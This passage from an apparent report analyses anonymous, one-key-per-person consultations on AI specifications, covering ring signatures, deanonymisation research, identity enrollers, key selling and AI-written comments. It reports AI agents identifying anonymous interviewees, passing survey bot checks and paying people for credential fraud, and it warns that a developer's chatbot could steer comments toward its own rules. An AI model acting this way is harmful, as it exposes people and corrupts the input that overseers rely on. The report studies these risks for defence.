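*An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser, Soska and colleagues, 2017) showed that observers could trace many early payments without breaking the cryptography. Payers could originally choose to have no decoys, and 64% of the payment inputs in the study had none. These payments also exposed people who did use decoys. If one payment openly spends coin A, and the ring for another contains only coins A and B, the second payment must have spent B. An observer can then rule B out of other rings too. Möser and colleagues repeated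 this step and deduced the real coin for 63% of the inputs that had decoys.

The age of the coins was another clue, because people tended to spend coins soon after receiving them, whereas the software chose many older coins as decoys. Möser and colleagues estimated that guessing the newest coin in the ring would be right about 80% of the time.

Monero made decoys compulsory in March 2016, and the share of inputs for which observers could deduce the real coin fell from 95% that month to 20% in January 2017. Rings now contain 16 coins. According to *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024), a better method of choosing decoys has also stopped observers from finding the real coin by guessing the newest one. But the method relies on data from Monero's first three years, and people's spending habits have changed since. Research published by Monero (2025) found that an attacker who knows the current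 habits has a 1 in 4.2 chance of picking the real coin, instead of 1 in 16.

Monero's developers plan to replace rings. *Full-Chain Membership Proofs Development* (Parker, 2024) describes a proof that shows only that the spent coin is somewhere on the blockchain, which would raise the anonymity set from 16 to about 100 million. The change had no launch date as of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*.

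Most of these weaknesses come from choosing decoys. If everyone in a consultation uses the whole roll as the ring, nobody has to choose decoys. Elimination still works, but it reveals less. If 300 of 1,000 participants publicly claim their comments, an observer can narrow the author of any other comment only to the remaining 700.

Ghost keys also have a close equivalent in Monero. In a "black marble" attack, someone floods the system with their own coins and can then rule those coins out whenever they appear as decoys. A researcher's 2025 funding proposal to Monero lists work on one such attack in 2024 and on countermeasures against spy nodes, which are computers that join the network to watch where payments come from. A larger ring does not hide a participant's internet address either.

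### Identifying people from what they write

These precautions don't hide the text of a comment. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The interviews are a fair guide to the risk in a consultation, since interviews and consultation comments both contain people's views about AI and often mention their work.

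Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific published works, using widely available AI models with web search. Lermen and colleagues then tested an AI agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. The agent gave a name for 11 and no name for the other 22, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Each attempt to identify a person cost between $1 and $4.

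*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 people (3.4%) whom the model named consistently over repeated attempts. Nobody outside Anthropic knows for certain who the interviewees were, so Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They wrote 822 synthetic interviews around public facts about real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked AI models to name the person behind each one. The five best set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time.

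The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. For the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Three models could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, because they had learned enough about them in training.

Everyone in this test had posted about themselves online, so the results overstate the risk to a typical commenter. The risk also depended on occupation. On average, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their film credits with many other people. Researchers who comment on a model specification may therefore be among the easiest participants to identify.

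Writing style can identify people even when they reveal nothing about their lives. The journalist Piper (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column, and it named Piper as the most likely author. It failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little, though it sometimes named other members of the same social circle. Stevens, a much less prominent blogger, repeated the test, and Claude identified Stevens too (*Claude knows who you are*, 2026). These are individual trials, but *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports a more systematic experiment, in which AI models picked the author of an anonymised scientific text from a shortlist of experts in the same field 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

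The author of every comment is on the consultation's roll, so an attacker can use the roll as a list of possible authors. A long roll offers less protection than one might expect. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the discussion site Hacker News, with their method set so that 90% of the matches were correct. As the number of possible accounts rose from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people they found fell only from 68% to 55%.

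People who have published little are harder for strangers to identify than for an AI developer whose chatbot they use. If the developer keeps their conversations under their names, it has the kind of writing samples that Piper's friends had never published. It could compare those samples with the comments without help from the enrolment authority.

### Linked comments, rankings and votes

Several comments under one tag are easier to trace to their author than the same comments without a shared tag. A participant might mention being a nurse in one comment, living on a Scottish island in another, and having a deaf child in a third. Thousands of people fit each description, but perhaps only one fits all three, and the tag shows that the same person wrote all three comments.

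Lermen and colleagues measured this effect with 9,781 users of the discussion site Reddit. They split each person's film comments into two profiles and used AI models to match them. Again, 90% of the matches the models made were correct. The models correctly matched 3.1% of people whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

Giving each topic a separate label makes it harder to link one person's comments across topics, although similar wording might still connect them. Replacing a comment that revealed too much does little if the first version stays online. Even if the organiser deletes that version, other people may already have copies.

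Rankings and fixed choices contain no writing style or personal stories, but a long series of them can still be unique. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so five such rankings have nearly eight million possible combinations, far more than the number of people on a roll of 10,000. An attacker needs another record of the same person's choices to identify who produced a unique pattern. Lermen and colleagues cite the best-known example, in which researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews on another website. Few people have published their rankings of AI answers, so this kind of contribution is much safer than free text. The main exception is someone who has answered the same questions under their own name, perhaps in an earlier survey by the same developer.

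Wen and Li tested several common methods of editing free text to make it safer and found that they work only partly. The test used 143 of their synthetic interviews, each of which at least one model had previously identified.

| What Wen and Li did | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Masked names, places and similar details | 62% |
| Masked those details and paraphrased the text | 46% |
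| Removed phrases likely to help an attacker | 35% |
| Replaced personal details with false ones | 34% |
| Told the AI model not to identify anyone | 22% |

After Wen and Li masked names and places, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews, which the averages don't show. The instruction in the last row protects people only if the attacker chooses to include it.

Participants have to edit their own comments before signing, because any later change invalidates the signature. Adding false details to hide their identity could mislead the developer, for example by turning a problem in hospitals into one in schools. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that estimates how easily a text could be traced to its author and suggests safer wording. Participants would do best to run such a tool on their own devices.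 If they used the AI developer's chatbot instead, the developer would receive the original comment along with their login.

### What a disclosed private key proves

Evidence from a private key is much harder to deny than a match based on writing style, because even a good style match is only a guess. In the worked example of the 2004 scheme, anyone who learns member 2's private key can compute both the public key 9 on the roll and the tag 18 on the comment, which together prove that member 2's key signed the comment. A court, an employer or the police could therefore demand the key, and a person buying contributions could ask for it as a receipt.

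Participants could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show which tag is theirs without revealing the key. This would help someone wrongly accused, but it creates pressure on everyone else to do the same. If an employer asked 1,000 staff on a roll to prove they had not written a critical comment, and 990 did so, the author would be one of the ten who refused.

Participants also cannot protect themselves by handing over a false key. A false key would have to match their public key but produce a different tag, and anyone who could find such a key could also use it to contribute twice. The scheme has to rule out such keys to keep the count reliable, so a participant's real key can be used to prove which contribution they wrote.

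A participant can, however, delete the key once the consultation closes, and software could do this automatically. The participant would then have no key to hand over, but would have to enrol a new one for the next consultation. If people need their keys to revise their comments, deletion can't protect them while the consultation is open.

The original 2001 ring signatures avoid this problem because they have no tag, so even someone with every member's private key could not tell who had signed.

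Some linkable schemes keep the unconditional anonymity of those signatures by building each public key from two secret numbers, x and z:

y = g^x × f^z

Here f is another public base, and the tag is still h^x. For any tag and any public key on the roll, some value of z makes the key consistent with the tag. Even an observer with unlimited computing power therefore can't tell which member made the tag, so a future quantum computer would not reveal who wrote old comments. A participant can still prove authorship by revealing both x and z, because finding a different pair for the same public key is infeasible.

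This protection weakens linkability. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2023), in *On The Impossibility of Providing Strong Anonymity in Blockchains*, argue that a linkable ring signature cannot combine the strongest forms of anonymity and linkability. The equation above shows why. Many pairs of secret numbers fit each public key, so a cheat with unlimited computing power could find several and get a different tag from each. It makes sense for a consultation to favour anonymity, because a cheat has only a few weeks to find a second pair, while an observer can keep the published comments for decades.

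### Giving a group the power to reveal authors

Some designers want signers to be identifiable even without their help. *Deanonymizable Scoped Linkable Ring Signatures* (Naghmouchi and Laurent, 2026) proposes a scheme in which any k of N independent parties can together reveal who signed. The scheme is designed for medical research, where patients consent anonymously but researchers may later need to identify one of them.

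The N parties share a private key, S, and publish the matching public key, Y = g^S. Each signer's software encrypts the signer's own public key, y, by picking a random number r and adding two values to the signature:

C₁ = g^r

C₂ = y × Y^r

The signature also proves that y is the signer's own public key, so a signer cannot encrypt somebody else's. To reveal the author, k parties apply their shares of S to C₁ and combine the results to get C₁^S, which equals Y^r. Dividing C₂ by this number gives y. In the small-number example, if S = 3 and r = 7, member 2's signature contains C₁ = 13 and C₂ = 16. The parties compute 13^3 modulo 23, which is 12. Dividing 16 by 12 modulo 23 gives 9, member 2's public key. The key can then be matched to a name in the enrolment authority's records.

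The parties could use this power to identify someone who had made a credible threat of violence. They could also use it if auditors discovered a ghost key after the count. The organiser could then remove that key's contribution instead of discarding the whole result, provided the parties had a way to search for one key without revealing the rest. Splitting the power among several parties is safer than giving it to a single manager, which is how group signatures work.

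But participants would have to trust that k of the parties will never misuse their power to reveal who signed a comment. In Naghmouchi and Laurent's design, the parties submit their results to a program on a blockchain, which publicly marks the signature as revealed. Nothing prevents k of them from combining their results in private. A court with authority over k of them could order them to cooperate, and they could identify the author of any comment for as long as copies of it existed. Employees of the developer and people living under repressive governments would have good reason not to take part.

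The signatures in Fujisaki and Suzuki's *Traceable Ring Signature* (2007) don't give any third party the power to identify contributors, but they would still reveal the identities of people who revise their comments.

The medical argument does not apply well to AI consultations. A doctor may need to find a patient who is in danger, but an organiser rarely needs a commenter's name, since tags already identify repeat contributions and moderators can remove abusive text. Most consultations would be better off without the power to reveal authors. An organiser that insists on having it should tell people before they enrol, and choose parties in enough countries that no single court can compel k of them.

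## Does one enrolled key stand for one person's own view?

Counting the tags in a consultation shows how many keys were used. An AI developer can treat that number as a count of opinions only if the enrolment authority gave each eligible person exactly one key and each participant used it to give their own view. Some organisations are much better placed than others to give each person one key, but none controls how people use their keys afterwards.

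### Company accounts and survey panels

An AI company could enrol people most cheaply through their existing accounts with it, but many people have more than one. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones. At the same rates, about 140 keys on a roll of 1,000 would not belong to a separate person. In the earlier example, where a clause had 318 supporters and 282 opponents, 37 extra keys were enough to reverse the result. Ordinary duplicates would probably be split between the two sides, but a campaigner's duplicates would all be used for the same side.

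Enrolment through accounts also shuts out people who don't use the company's products, including those who avoid AI because they object to it. And it gives the company that writes the specification control of the roll, which critics have most reason to reject.

If a survey firm enrols the participants, the developer has less direct control over the roll, though it still chooses and pays the firm. The firm can compare applicants' payment details and addresses to find people who have joined twice. But the AI agent that passed survey companies' checks in 2025 suggests that the usual online checks won't keep out software, so the firm would also have to verify identities. Paying 1,000 participants $10 an hour for half an hour each would cost $5,000, before the firm's own fee. The firm would also find it hard to reach people who never join survey panels.

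### State identity systems

Governments already keep records meant to give each person one legal identity. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds identity data signed by the state, and each set of data must be unique within that state.

As of early December 2026, the EU's wallet design does not support one anonymous entry per person. A wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each organisation that asks, so people could enrol without giving their names. But as Porcelli explains, a user can currently hold several pseudonyms with the same organisation, or delete one and create another. One person could therefore enrol repeatedly. The European Commission has discussed a pseudonym that limits how many identities each person can have, as a defence against troll farms. The wallet's technical framework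 keeps this as a requirement, but the current design cannot meet it. People may also have several wallets, each with its own pseudonyms, and the design does not tie these to a single set of identity data.

An enrolment authority could get around this by asking the wallet for identifying details instead of a pseudonym. It would check that nobody with those details already had a key, then add the applicant's public key to the roll. The authority would know who had enrolled, but the linkable ring signatures would still hide which contribution each person wrote. The missing feature therefore matters less for a consultation with a roll than for a website meant to admit each visitor once without identifying them. The authority would first have to register as an organisation that relies on the wallet, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026.

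The wallet shuts out people who live outside the EU and those without a suitable device. A state can also revoke someone's identity data, which would stop them enrolling in later consultations. If the state runs enrolment itself, it learns who wanted to take part.

Switzerland is outside the EU scheme, and its voters narrowly approved a separate state e-ID in September 2025. A person entitled to both a Swiss and an EU identity could eventually enrol with each, unless the authority could match the two. Passports and identity cards cover far more countries than either scheme, but they have the same weakness with dual nationals and don't help people without an official identity document.

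States are independent of AI developers in a way that contractors are not, but they have their own interests, since they regulate AI models and some would like those models not to criticise the government. A state that controlled enrolment could enrol invented citizens as easily as any other issuer could.

### How World ID enrols people

World, formerly Worldcoin, identifies people by their irises, using a spherical camera called the Orb made by its parent company, Tools for Humanity. According to the vendor's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a person's face and eyes to confirm that they are a real human, turns the iris images into an iris code, and checks that the person has never enrolled at an Orb before. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone. Someone who passes receives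 a World ID.

An iris code is a long string of bits that describes the texture of the iris. Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because the lighting, the angle and the position of the eyelids change. The system therefore has to count how many bits differ between two codes, and it treats them as a match if the difference falls below a threshold. This works because codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half their bits, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. Comparing hashes of the codes would not work, because changing one bit produces a completely different hash.

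Iris matching can be very accurate. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) describes a test on 632,500 images from a border-control programme in the Middle East. With reasonable thresholds, fewer than one in 200 billion comparisons between different eyes gave a false match. If World's check did equally well when comparing one eye from each newcomer with those of 17.9 million people, it would wrongly reject at most about one newcomer in 11,000. A stricter threshold for a match turns away fewer honest people but misses more real matches, which lets more people enrol twice.

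A central database of iris codes would be a serious privacy risk, because people cannot change their eyes. World therefore uses multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the full data. In the simplest version, the system splits each value into random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to it. To hide a 1 modulo 23, for example, it could give three computers the shares 9, 20 and 18. They sum to 47, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, but no single share reveals anything. The computers can use such shares to check whether two codes match. In *Large-Scale MPC*, Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) developed a version fast enough for World's system, using three parties with eight high-end graphics processors each.

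Biometric Update reports that organisations other than Tools for Humanity and the World Foundation run all the computers in a later version of the system. The computers return only whether there was a match, which protects the iris codes unless enough of the operators collude. But the computers can't detect whether a new code came from a living eye, so everyone has to trust the Orbs for that. Anyone who could make an Orb approve invented codes could enrol people who don't exist, and no duplicate check would find them.

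Unlike the EU wallet, World ID already lets a holder prove in zero knowledge that they have a World ID and give a value specific to the consultation. This value works like a linkage tag, so the consultation can accept one anonymous entry per World ID. The organiser would need to require verification at an Orb, because Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reports that each company using the system chooses the level of verification, and that there are two easier levels, a selfie and a government identity document.

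### Who has a World ID, and who objects

About 17.9 million people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population, had signed up with World by April 2026, according to Axios, which cites the company. Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, so a consultation open only to people who had signed up would exclude nearly everyone in the countries where the largest AI developers have their headquarters. World planned to add enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles to put most residents within five to ten minutes of one. It also began offering to place Orbs in employers' offices in October 2026, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026).

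Several authorities have ordered World to stop collecting biometric data or delete what it had collected. The table combines Torpey's account with Biometric Update's report on the German case.

| Place | Date | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning | The collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Bavaria, Germany | December 2024 | Begin deleting data | The process did not comply with EU data protection law |
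| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete data collected in the country | Payments in World's cryptocurrency had induced people to consent |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Cease and desist | The same kind of payment made consent invalid |

Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also intervened. In Kenya, the company had offered people tokens worth about 8,000 shillings. Nairobi Law Monthly (2026) reports that Kenya's data regulator confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026.

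World appealed against the Bavarian order. According to Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals*, the company says that the investigation concerned outdated technology, and that it has since stopped storing iris codes and deleted the old ones. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, also cites the project's open-source code as evidence that people do not have to give their photos to anyone at World.

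Deleting iris data creates a problem for a system meant to give each person only one identity. Once someone's data is gone, the system can't recognise them if they enrol again. They could end up with two World IDs unless the system cancels their first one when it deletes the data.

Other private identity companies face similar legal risks. Yoti decided to halt its Digital ID app in Spain on 10 September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Existing users kept the app but lost updates, and an appeal could restore the service. If this happened to a consultation's only enroller while enrolment was open, people in one country would lose their only way to join.

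A separate problem is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World. If OpenAI used World ID to enrol people for a consultation on its Model Spec, he would have ties to both the company that wrote the document and the body that decides who counts as a person. The outside computers and open-source code partly address this concern by making it harder for anyone at World to misuse iris data. They do less to reassure a critic who suspects that the Orbs could enrol people who do not exist. Anthropic or Microsoft could use World ID without this conflict, but they would be relying on a company linked to a competitor.

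### Groups that meet or vouch for each other

Local groups offer the most independence from both companies and states. For example, people could meet in many places at the same hour and each receive one key, since nobody can attend two meetings at once. A university, library or residents' association could run each meeting. This needs no biometric database, but it takes a lot of organising, and anyone who is working, ill or caring for a child at that hour misses out.

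Idena, a blockchain project, tried something similar online by making its members take tests at the same time. The tests showed that a human was present, but not that the human controlled the account afterwards. Porcelli cites research showing that the network split into hidden pools, and that operators known as "puppeteers" controlled most of them. At best, the operators paid members for the use of their keys. In May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts.

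*De-SyRIS* (Ľaš, Homoliak and Mariani, 2026) proposes a system that needs no central issuer. People who know each other check each other's faces, and software looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting network of connections. The system has been tested in simulations with 1,000 entities, but simulations cannot show whether real people would use their own faces to verify a friend's fake account, either as a favour or for money.

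The table compares the possible enrollers.

| Enroller | Detecting duplicates | People likely to be left out | Cost to the organiser | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's accounts | Poor | Non-users | Very low | None |
| Survey firm | Fair | People who don't join panels | A payment to each participant | Limited, because the developer pays |
| State identity system | Good within one country | Foreign residents without local ID, people without a suitable device | Low where wallets exist | Good, but governments have their own interests |
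| World ID with an Orb check | Good | People far from an Orb or unwilling to be scanned | Low where Orbs exist | Poor for OpenAI, better for others |
| Local groups | Good if everyone meets at once | People who can't attend or know no members | High | Good |

For a consultation in one EU country, an independent body that checks state wallets looks like the best choice once the wallets are available. No single enroller would work for a worldwide consultation, so an organiser would have to combine several and accept that some people would qualify with more than one.

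### Buying and renting keys

Even if every person has exactly one key, a buyer can collect other people's keys. In May 2023, before World's official launch, a Chinese news outlet reported that people were buying World credentials for as little as $30. Gizmodo reports that the sellers were in Cambodia, Kenya and a few other countries. The company said the sellers were transferring verified World IDs to another person's app, not selling iris scans. According to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), the company acknowledged the trade and set out plans to contain it.

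The trade continued in at least one country, Singapore, where police arrested four men and a woman suspected of involvement in buying and selling Worldcoin accounts and seized more than 200 mobile phones (Singapore Police Force, 2024). The police warned that people who give away or sell their accounts could be liable for crimes others commit with them. CoinDesk (2024) later quoted Tools for Humanity as saying that the people under investigation had no connection with Worldcoin or its operations.

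In each of these cases the iris check could have worked perfectly. Each account belonged to a different real person, who then let someone else use it. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise argues that the guarantees of credentials such as World ID hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

World's later face check makes a transfer harder because it compares a live selfie with the image from the Orb, so a buyer who has only the seller's credential would fail. But a cooperative seller can pass the face check and then submit whatever the buyer wants. Porcelli cites research on an online marketplace where AI agents offer humans payments, with a median of $25, for tasks that include credential fraud and getting past login checks.

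Designers have proposed making keys riskier to share. In one proposal that Porcelli describes, a seller who helps a buyer use a token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. If that secret also controlled something valuable, such as the seller's other accounts, most people would hesitate to risk it for $30. However, no standard includes this. It would also be harsh on people whose relatives or employers force them to hand over a key.

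A buyer does not need the key if the seller can prove which contribution is theirs. Keeler and Smyth describe how a receipt that lets voters check their own votes also lets them show a buyer how they voted. With linkable ring signatures, the seller can disclose the private key or prove in zero knowledge that a particular tag is theirs. Written comments make this even simpler, because the buyer can give each seller a slightly different text and pay once it appears on the public board with a valid signature. Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, warn that a well-funded buyer could automate this at scale through an anonymously funded program on a blockchain.

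Letting participants revise their comments does not solve the problem of bought or coerced comments. Estonia's online elections let voters secretly replace a vote that someone forced them to cast. But on a consultation's public board, a participant's second contribution carries the same tag as the first, so a buyer who knows the tag can wait until the consultation closes and pay only if the participant has not changed the comment.

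### When buying a result is worth the money

Selling could still be too expensive to matter. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for organisations that vote on a blockchain. In many of them, each digital token gives one vote, so the rich dominate. Some designers propose quadratic voting, where someone with *w* tokens gets √*w* votes. A holder of 10,000 tokens then has 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if the holder splits the tokens equally between 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000.

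Bennett and colleagues proved that per-account fees reduce the benefit of splitting across accounts but don't remove it. Using past votes at Uniswap, they calculated that an attacker would need about $300 million in tokens to match the other voters under ordinary voting, but only about $75,000 under quadratic voting.

Personhood credentials would stop the splitting if people could not trade them. Since people can, Bennett and colleagues conclude that the credentials protect a vote only when buying enough of them costs more than the attacker expects to gain. The same condition applies to a consultation where each person has one vote. If an attacker needs *N* keys at a price of *P* each and values the result at *V*, the attack is profitable when *N* × *P* is less than *V*.

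In the example of the disputed clause, an opponent could win by 319 to 318 by buying keys from 37 people who had not responded. At $30 each, this would cost $1,110. Paying 19 of the clause's supporters to change sides would cost $570 and also defeat it, by 301 to 299. A company with a commercial interest in the clause could easily afford either amount.

A much larger consultation is harder to buy. In the net-neutrality case, the broadband industry's campaign spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million fake comments. At $30 each, the same number of keys would have cost about $255 million, and $4.2 million would have bought only 140,000. The attacker would also have had to find a willing seller for each key, and some of the sellers would have revealed the scheme.

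These sums rest on a price from 2023, when World was giving out cryptocurrency, which may be why buyers wanted the accounts. A key for one consultation on a model specification might be worth less to its owner, and renting it for five minutes should cost less than buying it. Still, the figures suggest that keys would deter mass fakery but would be a weak defence for a small, close vote.

### Fake credentials as a defence against coercion

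Some electronic voting systems try to make purchased votes worthless by giving voters fake credentials as well as real ones. A voter can sell a fake credential, or hand it to someone who is threatening them, and then vote with the real one in private. The votes look identical, but only those cast with real credentials count. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson first proposed this approach, which requires a way to give voters their real credentials without a coercer seeing.

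Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP*, designed an in-person registration system for this purpose. The voter shows identification to an official, leaves any electronic devices outside, and enters a private booth with a kiosk, a receipt printer and a stack of envelopes. Each envelope has a different random code printed on it. In the 2024 version, the voter makes a real credential in four steps:

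1. The voter scans a ticket from the check-in desk.
2. The kiosk prints a code and a symbol on a receipt.
3. The voter picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans the code on it.
4. The kiosk prints two more codes, and the voter puts the finished receipt in the envelope.

To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole receipt at once. The voter marks the envelopes to remember which is which, and can make as many fakes as time allows.

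The order of these steps matters because the kiosk has to prove that the real credential matches an encrypted copy on the public record. The proof consists of a commitment from the kiosk, a random challenge from the envelope, and a response from the kiosk. If the kiosk prints its commitment before it reads the challenge, it can give a correct response only if the credential is real. A kiosk that reads the challenge first can fake the proof by choosing any response and working backwards to a commitment that fits.

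Using the numbers from the earlier worked example, suppose the public key is 8 and the challenge is 6. Without knowing the private key, the kiosk can pick 5 as the response and compute 2^5 × 8^6, which leaves remainder 2 on division by 23. If it prints 2 as the commitment, anyone who later checks the three numbers will find them valid. TRIP's actual proof has two equations of this kind. A linkable ring signature uses the same method to fill in the places of the members who did not sign.

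The finished real and fake credentials both pass the check, and only the person in the booth saw the order in which the kiosk printed them. A voter therefore knows which credential is real but cannot prove it to a buyer. People controlled too closely to hide even a piece of paper can leave with only fake credentials and assign their real vote to a political party.

In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino and colleagues tested the system on 150 people in a suburban park in Boston. All of them registered and voted in a mock election, and 120 learned about fake credentials. Of those 120, 96% understood what the fakes were for and 53% said they would make one in a real election. However, 10% voted with a fake credential by mistake, so their votes would not have counted and they would not have known. Of all 150 participants, 83% completed the process correctly without help.

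Many of the participants considered coercion a real problem. About a quarter of them had experienced some form of voter coercion or vote-buying, or knew someone who had. They most often named family members as the source, and 11% mentioned an employer.

The researchers also secretly programmed some kiosks to give voters only fake credentials, as a dishonest registrar might do to keep the real ones. Only 10% of the people who used these kiosks reported the problem to staff, rising to 47% among those whose instruction video had warned about hacked kiosks. Even a low reporting rate can expose large-scale cheating. If each victim had an independent 10% chance of noticing and reporting the theft, a kiosk that stole 37 credentials would have only about a 2% chance of going unreported. Officials would then have to believe the complaint, which might come from just one person who sounds confused.

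TRIP would be difficult to use in a consultation about an AI model because everyone would have to visit a supervised office, and the study's sessions took about half an hour each. TRIP also conflicts with the simple public recount that linkable ring signatures allow. If fake keys produced valid signatures that did not count, nobody could find the result by counting tags. Trusted talliers would have to remove the fakes and publish a proof that they had done so correctly, without revealing which ones they removed.

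This could work for votes on fixed statements, because the organiser needs to publish only the totals. It would be harder for written comments, because the developer's staff would have to know which comments were fake in order to ignore them, and keep that secret. If the final specification quoted or answered a comment, a buyer would have good reason to think the comment was real.

### Text written by AI or supplied by a campaign

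A person who has been neither paid nor threatened can also use their own key to submit words that somebody else wrote. Porcelli deliberately allows people to let software act for them, within the limit on each person's identities, and points out that a machine may still have made a web page that has a person behind it. Similarly, the linkage tag in a consultation shows that an enrolled key signed the text, but not who or what wrote it.

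Readers cannot reliably filter such text out. In one study that Porcelli cites, 4,600 participants could not tell which self-descriptions a language model had written. An organiser that rejected comments for sounding artificial would probably also reject some that people wrote themselves.

There is a good argument against trying to ensure that each key stands for a person's own view. People who sign a petition endorse somebody else's words, and people who join a campaign may agree with every sentence it gives them. AI can help someone who writes slowly or comments in a second language to make a point as clearly as a professional lobbyist. If the consultation is counting support for a proposal, what matters is whether each person agrees with it.

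The case against is stronger when the organiser wants reasons and experiences. If 5,000 people sign one campaign's text, they add only one argument. AI makes this less obvious by giving each person a different version. It can also invent events, such as a model's refusal putting a patient in danger, and the person who signs may not notice or care.

If many participants in a consultation about an AI model ask the developer's chatbot to write their comments, its training will influence what they say about how it should behave. A model trained to follow the current specification might make the current rules sound more reasonable than its users think they are. The developer could then mistake the effects of the model's training for public agreement.

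AI assistance seems acceptable when a person has read the text, agrees with it and can vouch for any experience it describes. But if an AI agent receives someone's key and submits a comment they never see, the developer learns little about that person's opinion. The organiser cannot tell these cases apart from the signatures. It could ask participants to confirm that they have read what they are signing and to say whether AI or a campaign helped to write it, but would have to take their word for it. It could also publish the number of signers separately from the number of distinct arguments, so that a campaign's 5,000 supporters are all counted without appearing to have made 5,000 independent arguments.
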